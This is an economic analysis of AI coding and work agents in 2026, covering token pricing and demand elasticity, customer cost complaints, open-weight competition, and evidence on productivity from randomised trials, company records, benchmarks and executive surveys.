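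A price cut therefore raises revenue only if *ε* is greater than 1. After a 41% fall like the one in Ramp's average price, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, customers would have to buy 69% more tokens for spending to stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy only 30% more, and spending would drop by 23%. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending would rise by 30%. Rolfes' condition for Anthropic, that usage must grow faster than the price per token declines, is too lenient for cuts this large.

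Agents could do more in 2026 than in 2025, so customers would have bought more even at 2025 prices. The elasticity of about 1.9 implied by the 13-fold price fall and 117-fold rise in quantity therefore overstates how strongly customers responded to price.

Dividing usage growth by the fall in price can give a badly misleading estimate of elasticity. In Anthropic's third quarter, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by $600 million, by the company's estimate in Nolan. That works out to an average price fall of about 3.4%, while usage grew by about 52%. The implied elasticity is roughly 15, which is absurdly high. Better models, new customers and extra computing capacity must explain most of the growth.

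The $600 million is also small compared with what price cuts on Epoch AI's trend would have cost Anthropic. If its average price had fallen by 47% that quarter, the same usage would have been worth $32 billion at the old prices, and the cuts would have cost it $15 billion.

A better test would be a large price cut on an otherwise unchanged model, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, 2026. Luna's usage would have to rise fivefold to bring in as much money as before.

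### Complaints about bills

Customers were openly complaining about the cost of agents by mid-2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said that some organisations had already cut back because of consumption costs.

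The two best-known cases involve Uber and Microsoft. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences shortly before the end of its financial year. Willison thinks both stories are overblown, because Uber set its budget in 2025, before Claude Code became really useful, and Microsoft wanted its engineers to use its own rival agent. He considers it a sign of a good product when customers dislike the price but still pay it.

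That's a fair reading of Uber's overspend, which shows that demand was higher than Uber had planned for. It is less convincing for Microsoft, where a reporter's sources said the decision was partly financial. A company that has used up its budget by spring also has good reason to set limits for the following year.

Spending data from Ramp's customers gave the complaints some support. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders, which supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* had already noted that businesses were adopting Anthropic's Fable model more slowly than expected.

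The August dip may be mostly noise, though. Many engineers take holidays that month, and Ramp revises its figures as late transactions come in. It had just raised its July figure for the top 1% by 8%, from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000. A similar revision to August would shrink the dip to about 3%. The shift away from frontier models is more worrying for the sellers, because holidays can't easily explain it.

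### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learnt in training, so anyone with enough chips can run it and many companies can compete to host it. Forkast described Kimi K3 as the first such model to reach the frontier tier, though it trailed Fable 5 on the broadest benchmarks. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

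PitchBook (2026) argues that customers should compare the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

PitchBook's representative task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At the prices above, one attempt costs $1.20 with Fable 5 and $0.36 with Kimi K3. A model at a quarter of the price is still cheaper if it needs three tries, contrary to PitchBook's claim, because three tries cost three quarters as much as one try with the more expensive model. Counting only tokens, the cheaper model costs less unless it fails very often.

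The cost of checking work can make a cheaper model more expensive per completed task. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time and Kimi K3 60% (invented rates), and someone spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt. A completed task then costs $12.44 with Fable 5 and $17.27 with Kimi K3. PitchBook adds that a model which misreads a task once tends to misread it again, so retries help less than this calculation implies. Cheap models are therefore a greater threat to expensive ones where software can check the output, as with many coding tasks, than where people have to check it.

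So far few American businesses have switched to open-weight or Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that serve these models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. This is an imperfect proxy, since those platforms offer hundreds of models of all kinds. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Ramp doubted that Chinese models would spread widely, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic could respond with better products and use their advantages in distribution and trust.

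But the businesses using these platforms were mostly heavy users of AI. Since a small number of heavy users supply most of the sellers' business revenue, 6% of companies could account for much more than 6% of the money at risk.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat to frontier developers than they appear, because the developers' own models are also quickly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good reason to expect the developers to keep their customers, but it is weaker evidence about their revenue, because a seller that matches a rival's lower price earns less from each task.

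### The sellers cut prices

OpenAI's July 30 price cuts also took 20% off the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra. The Stack reported that OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency gains, which would mean its costs had fallen too. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 without explaining why.

On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same base price as Fable 5 but with cheaper caching, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The price of rereading cached text fell by 75%, to $0.25 per million tokens. The Free Press Journal put the overall saving at about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for heavily agentic tasks.

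Agents benefit most because they reread so much. In the earlier 31-call example, the model reads 70,000 tokens for the first time and rereads 1.17 million from the cache. If it also writes 500 tokens in each call, the job costs about $2.65 at Fable 5's prices and $1.77 at Fable 5.1's, a saving of a third, even though Anthropic didn't lower its headline price. A chatbot that answers one question rereads little and saves almost nothing.

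Customers kept increasing their usage, and revenue grew by nearly half at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter despite the price cuts.

Run-rate figures are more recent. Anthropic's run-rate rose 38% between early May and the end of July. If Sacra's estimate for the end of October is right, it rose another 23% over the next three months, which included the August dip and most of the price cuts.

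## Controlled experiments: what agents add to output

Rising sales show that customers want agents, but not how much they get for their money. A company that ships more software after buying agents may also have hired more programmers that year. Comparing people who use agents with people who don't has a similar problem, because those who choose to use agents may be better at their jobs or have easier work.

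Random assignment deals with this. Researchers randomly choose, usually with software, which people or tasks get the agent. Skill, motivation and difficulty then differ between the groups only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups get bigger. They report the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the agent may have made no difference. The result applies only to the people, tasks and tools in the trial, which is a serious limit when the tools change every few months.

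### Experienced programmers

METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

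Listing the jobs before the coin flip matters because many other measures of programming output are easy to inflate. If researchers count lines of code, for example, an AI tool can raise the count by writing wordier code that does the same thing. Researchers haven't agreed on an alternative. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple general answer.

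In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

This was a demanding setting for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code, had strict quality standards, and were very familiar to the developers. The tools are also long out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant was unsure whether they had used agents at all at the start of the study, and found that later models needed far less guidance. The 19% figure is therefore mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because they misestimated AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, and much of the other evidence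 on agents consists of people's estimates of the time they saved.

METR began a second study in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in this table mean AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
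| Second study, 10 people from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

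For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on five of them and nothing on the rest, an average saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that suit AI out of the study, the researchers see an average saving of 17% on the remaining seven.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. The overall saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit from AI, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back. The participant from the first study also described withholding some tasks, so the original slowdown may be somewhat overstated too.

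Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several at once, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. An agent that runs for an hour may need only ten minutes of a person's attention, and the employer's costs depend on those ten minutes.

METR's estimates are too uncertain to settle whether agents pay for themselves. A programmer who works 160 hours a month at $100 an hour costs $16,000. Using Claude Code as heavily as Willison did would cost a business about $1,220 a month, so the agent has to save 7.6% of the programmer's time to break even. A 4% saving is worth $640 and an 18% saving $2,880. Both of the later confidence intervals include the break-even point.

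Saving time on a first version can also mean spending more time later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students program a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent running on GPT-4.1 that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

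The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Everyone then extended their program without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code. These were students on a short exercise, and the chatbot was deliberately unhelpful, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. But companies maintain software for years, and a trial that ends when the first version works would not detect this loss of understanding.

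### Job interviews and advertisements

In the largest trial of an agent, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other businesses, on about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, reports 53,660 applications in the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers.

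Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. All three differences were significant at the 1% level. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the agent to do no better than they did.

Later outcomes suggest that recruiters didn't make more offers simply by lowering their standards, although they did give higher scores to interviews they hadn't conducted themselves. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to last a month, and the 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The agent's interviews were more consistent and covered more topics on average, which may have given recruiters better information.

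But the agent didn't speed up hiring. Applicants got their interviews sooner because the agent was always available, but then waited a median of 6.7 days for a decision, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. Recruiters took longer to assess conversations they hadn't been part of. For people who ended up in a job, the whole process took a median of 22 days with the agent and 19 without, although that difference could be due to chance.

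Savings per interview were small too. Jabarian and Henkel estimated that a human interview cost $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. At $1.30, the recruiter would need 8,475 interviews to recover an assumed $10,000 setup cost. At $3.03, it would never recover that cost. At rich-country wages, with a human interview estimated at $6.37, the recruiter would recover the setup cost of the cheapest agent after 1,972 interviews. These are rough calibrations, not the company's accounts, but they suggest that in the Philippines better hiring was worth more to the buyer than cheaper interviews.

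Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at PSG after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable outcomes. Jabarian also said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best, so the result may not extend to hiring for a role such as finance director.

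An advertising experiment reported a larger gain. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 2,234 people either with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker, an increase of about two, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4.

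This result is per worker. The totals imply that a pair of people made about 7.7 advertisements and a person with an agent made about 5.8, so replacing the second person with an agent kept three quarters of the output for half the labour. That would be a good trade for an employer. But Ju and Aral didn't test people working alone. One person alone might also have made 5.8, in which case the agent added nothing to the count. Earlier studies they cite, in which AI helped people working alone, make that unlikely, but their experiment doesn't measure how much the agent contributed.

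Raters preferred the text from teams with an agent and the images from teams of two people. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from both kinds of team got clicks at about the same rate, and the data rule out a relative difference of much more than 5% in either direction. Working with an agent therefore produced more advertisements of about the same effectiveness. An advertiser that needs hundreds of variants would gain a lot from the extra output, but a think tank with one report to promote might need only three or four.

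### Why a faster task adds less to the whole job

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and an agent may speed up only some of them. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. An agent cuts the 12 hours to 6, but the programmer spends 2 more hours checking what it wrote. The same work now takes 36 hours. If the programmer fills the 4 hours saved with equally useful work, output rises by a factor of 40/36, or about 11%, even though writing the code took half as long.

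In general, if a task takes up a share *s* of working time, the agent saves a fraction *r* of the task's time, and checking adds back a fraction *c*, then output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s*(*r* − *c*))

In the example, *s* is 0.3, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is about 0.17. Five hours of checking cuts the gain in output from 18% to less than 3%. Even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would raise this programmer's output by only 43%, because the other 28 hours of work each week would remain. A larger gain would require the agent to take over more of the job.

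A trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba shows the same effect with real data. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose some of the workers to supervise an agent that could handle certain standard requests. Those requests made up only 5.8% of chats. They took 16.8% less time with the agent, but the average time across all chats fell by 3.2%.

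Even that improvement came only partly from the agent's own chats, which contributed about one percentage point when weighted by their number. Most of it came from the other 94.2% of chats, which took 1.8% less time, apparently because workers with fewer standard requests to answer could pay more attention to the rest. Customers also rated those chats slightly higher. The simple formula leaves out this kind of side benefit. It also treats chat time as labour, but these workers typically handled about three chats at once, so a shorter chat didn't save the same amount of paid time.

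Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Change in duration | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
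| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

The agent saved a lot of time when it succeeded, but a person had to take over in nearly two thirds of its chats, and those took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. The comparison relies on matching similar chats, since nobody can randomly assign which ones go wrong, so the exact figures are less reliable than the main result. Customers gave lower ratings even when the agent finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. A better agent would save more time, both by finishing more chats alone and by avoiding the delays when a person takes over.

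In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April, respondents reported that AI increased their speed more than the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

METR suspects that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive dashboard in one hour, when building it by hand would have taken ten. If the dashboard was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the gain is one hour, not the nine hours saved over building it by hand.

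Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

### Tests of whole paid jobs

Trials of agents are published long after newer tools have come out. The Alibaba and advertising experiments used agents from 2024, the interviews took place in the spring of 2025, and METR's second study tested tools from late 2025. Newer trials are under way. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a registry entry from Harvard Business School, describes an experiment at a large company in February 2026 but gives no results. Benchmarks produce results sooner because researchers can run each new model on the same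 work as soon as the model is released.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a benchmark of complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Evaluators then compare the result with what the human professional delivered. The score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good, so a nearly finished project counts as a failure.

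In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A model running at high effort does more work on each project, which normally costs more, so part of Fable 5.2's lead may come from spending more on each attempt.

For a client, the rise matters more than the percentages suggest. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $30, and judging the result takes $60 of the client's time (all invented figures). The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost is

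$30 + $60 + (1 − *p*) × $600

At the 2025 score of 2.5%, this comes to $675, so trying the agent costs more than it saves. The break-even success rate is 15%. At 21% the expected cost is $564, and at 41.3% it is $442, a saving of about a quarter. Demand for agents could therefore rise suddenly as success rates pass the break-even rate. That rate varies by job and is higher where the work is hard to check or a failed attempt causes a costly delay.

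The index doesn't use random assignment, and it tests agents working alone. A freelancer who uses an agent and fixes its mistakes might benefit even on projects the agent fails. But a score of 41.3% doesn't mean agents could replace 41.3% of freelancers, who also find clients, agree on what the client wants and revise the work afterwards.

Scores look higher on tests that give partial credit. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office-style knowledge work, scores each piece of work against a rubric listing what it should contain or get right. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1%, and the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 52.0% and 61.8%. Its lead was much narrower than on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored about twice as high as its nearest rival.

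All-or-nothing scoring can produce that pattern. If a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it averages 90% on a rubric but completes the whole project only 35% of the time. Raising the 90% rate to 95% adds five points to the rubric score and increases the share of projects completed to 60%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase how much work a buyer can hand over without repairing the result.

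AA-Briefcase also compares models' work head to head and rates them with the Elo system from chess. Fable 5.2 scored 1785, while a model that met only 61.2% of the rubric scored 1800. A 15-point gap means the higher-rated model's work would be preferred about 52% of the time, so the two are practically level even though Fable 5.2 met more of the rubric.

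## Records and case reports from companies that use agents

Company records can cover thousands of people for months or years, much longer than most trials, so they can show slow effects such as a growing backlog of code awaiting review. But because managers rarely assign tools at random, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

Most of these studies count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Colleagues usually review each one before someone merges it into the program. A pull request can be anything from a one-word correction to a whole new feature.

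### How a staggered rollout can stand in for an experiment

When people start using an agent at different times, researchers can compare those who have just started with those who haven't yet. Suppose one team starts in March, and its output rises from 100 pull requests a month to 130. Over the same months, a team that won't start until September goes from 100 to 110. The second team's rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the agent's effect is

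(130 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 20 pull requests a month

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the agent, both teams' output would have changed by the same amount, even if one team was more productive than the other. Researchers can check whether the teams' output moved in parallel before March, but not whether it would have continued to do so without the agent.

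Estimates of a coding agent's effect may be too high because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tested for this by running their analysis on two products without AI: a paid plan on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Both appeared to cause a large jump in activity at first. The apparent effect of the GitHub plan then faded, and Docker's settled at 23%. The corresponding estimate for coding agents was 109%, so busy stretches probably explain only a small part of it.

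A poor choice of comparison group can also hide a real effect. Suppose researchers compare a team that started using an agent in September with one that started in March, and the March team's output is still rising because of the agent. The comparison subtracts that rise from the September team's gain, so it understates the agent's effect. Newer methods compare adopters only with people who haven't started, but few of them remain once most of a company has adopted the agent.

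### Output after adoption

In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago produced one of the first such studies of an agent, using data from the code editor Cursor. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already had Cursor with 8 that didn't. Merged pull requests rose by 39% in the first group relative to the trend in the second. Schulz adds in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, that the average size of a merged pull request didn't change significantly, which suggests that programmers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

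Sarkar compared changes over time at companies with and without the agent, not their levels of merging, although LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes companies with the agent as merging 39% more than those without it. The comparison group was also small, at eight organisations, and companies that bought Cursor early may have been changing in other ways. Since the 24 organisations already had Cursor's autocomplete, the 39% is best read as the gain from adding an agent to older AI tools.

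Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools when the company rolled out Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used the output of engineers who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests adopters would have merged without the tools. Over nearly four months, adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025, before the real rollout, and found almost no effect. All three work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

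*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

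Only part of this rise tracked each developer's own use of AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time. It could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between 1.46 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

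Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on token spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, also used large, old projects.

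The evidence is mixed on whether better models raise customers' output. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code and found that their gains rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or two others. Their test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the test couldn't detect improvements that reached everyone in the same month.

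### Review and defects

Total pull requests at the company with the doubling target grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the rollout and 68% by the end. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while AI review coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same author.

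The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This measure would miss faults that surface a year later, or code that works but is hard to modify.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on public projects, perhaps partly because they received less review. In May 2025, 34% of projects that received pull requests from agents merged all of them without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 13%, so agents' work was taking up more human attention.

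Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared 518 open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. Where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 36%. Where programmers already used AI code editors, commits rose by 3% on average and were about 35% below the expected level six months after adoption. In both groups, warnings from automated code checks rose by nearly a fifth, though the increase in the second group could be due to chance, and a score of how hard the code is to follow rose by 35% or more. Some projects had begun to diverge from their comparison projects before adoption, which makes the quality results less certain. Similarly, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found a large but temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in warnings and complexity after projects adopted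 Cursor.

Agents often reduce quality, but other evidence shows that this is not inevitable. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports that Java projects that adopted agents grew their code 12.8% faster with no significant change in the number of design flaws. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity and warnings rose less in projects with more developed practices for using AI, although duplicated code rose by 31% in the projects with the most advanced set-ups. In customer service at Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found no significant overall change in repeat contacts or ratings.

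### Why counts of code don't measure value

*Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public GitHub commits in February 2026 and forecast that its share would exceed 20% by the end of the year. The estimate shows that many people use the tool, but it doesn't measure the value of the code, since a commit can belong to a bank's payment system or an abandoned weekend project. It also excludes companies' private code.

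Use is also uneven across projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found 25,264 pull requests from agents across 2,361 projects, and a small subset of the projects accounted for most of the intensive use. Programmers also don't accept everything agents write. In Cursor's data for June 2026, people merged only 59–67% of the pull requests from its cloud agents.

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code reached users by combining GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. These are their estimates for agents that work alongside a programmer, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

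| Output per developer | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% |
| Files changed | +187% |
| Commits | +109% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +26% |
| Software releases | +20% |

The gain shrinks because someone has to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. In their model, if the amount of code grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

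(*θA*^(−3) + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how heavily that stage depends on the code it receives. If *θ* is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the four. Good apps may need longer to find an audience, and software that companies write for their own use never appears in a marketplace.

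### Three case reports

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that answers calls for WellSpan, an American health system. The agent talked for an average of 850 hours a week, which the paper equates to the work of 28 full-time staff. This comparison assumes that an hour of the agent's talk achieves as much as an hour of a person's. WellSpan's call centres had been so short-staffed that they covered only half of its practices. Without the agent, many callers would probably have waited longer or given up, so the main benefit was extra capacity rather than saving 28 salaries.

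The same report says that the agent tried to reach 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results and had full conversations with 2,734. It gives the total patient contact from these calls as more than 350 hours, at an average of 3.3 minutes each. Even if all 5,019 patients who picked up had talked for that long, the total would be 276 hours.

The PwC case mentioned earlier, in which an insurance underwriting process went from ten weeks to ten days, comes from a report that Sacra cites. Those figures measure elapsed time, which may have little to do with labour. Suppose an application needs 20 hours of work and the rest of the ten weeks is spent waiting for documents and approvals. An agent that chases the documents could cut the wait by 80% without saving any of the 20 hours. Customers would get their insurance sooner, which may be worth a lot, but the insurer's wage bill would stay the same.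 The insurer might also have removed some of the delay by reorganising the process without AI.

Soon after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced that it would cancel the Claude Code licences mentioned earlier and told the affected engineers to move to Copilot CLI. In the study, engineers who used only Claude Code merged 11% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For engineers who used only Copilot CLI, the difference was 25%. Engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work, so these figures don't establish that Copilot CLI is better. Anthropic lost the licences even though the study linked Claude Code to higher output.

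### From time saved to money

The company with the doubling target published enough figures to attempt to calculate its net return. It spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code tokens in April 2026, up from $42 in July 2025. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44.3 monthly pull requests were due to AI, and each of those 14 cost about $61 in tokens.

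The study doesn't put a dollar value on a pull request, so the rest of the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose a developer costs $100 an hour and used to spend 48 hours a month writing code and 10 hours reviewing it. Writing 46% more code by hand would have taken another 22 hours. Longer working time explains up to a fifth of the gain, so the company should subtract that share. It should also subtract the cost of 46% more review, and the cost of setup and training, assumed to be $2,400 per developer spread over a year.

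| Per developer per month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the extra code | +$2,208 |
| Extra working time | −$442 |
| Tokens | −$856 |
| Extra review | −$460 |
| Setup and training | −$200 |
| Net return | +$250 |

This assumes that an extra pull request is worth as much as an ordinary one. The net return disappears if the extra one is worth less than about 89% as much. That is quite possible, because little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' data led to releases. But if AI caused the whole 2.09-fold rise, the same method gives a net return of about $2,040. The company may also have spent less on review than the table assumes, since its human reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code, but that would have raised the risk of undetected faults.

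O'Laughlin and colleagues claimed a much higher return, 10 to 30 times the cost. They compared an agent at $6–7 a day, the equivalent of a $200 monthly subscription, with an American knowledge worker at $350–500 a day. They did not count the time people spend checking the agent's work. At the company He and colleagues studied, tokens cost about $41 per working day, and each dollar spent on them produced about $2.60 worth of code before subtracting any other costs.

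At Anthropic's average gross margin of 85%, the seller in this example would keep about $730 of the $856 before paying for research and training, nearly three times the buyer's net return of $250.

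## Surveys of firms and national statistics

The return at the company with the doubling target may not be typical. Surveys cover thousands of ordinary firms, but they mostly record executives' estimates of AI's effects. METR's 2025 trial found that people can badly misjudge how AI affects even their own work.

### What executives report

The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and 12 co-authors ran the best of these surveys, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. They used existing panels, three of them run by central banks. In the American and British panels, earlier answers about sales and employment had closely tracked national statistics.

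Executives reported how AI had affected sales per employee at their firm over the past three years, choosing between a large rise (more than 5%), a small rise, no impact, a small fall and a large fall. The researchers counted large changes as 7.5% and small ones as 2.5%. On average, 89% of firms reported no impact, and the mean gain was 0.29%. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

The US Census Bureau got a similar answer about jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in 95.7% of responses between November 2025 and February 2026, businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

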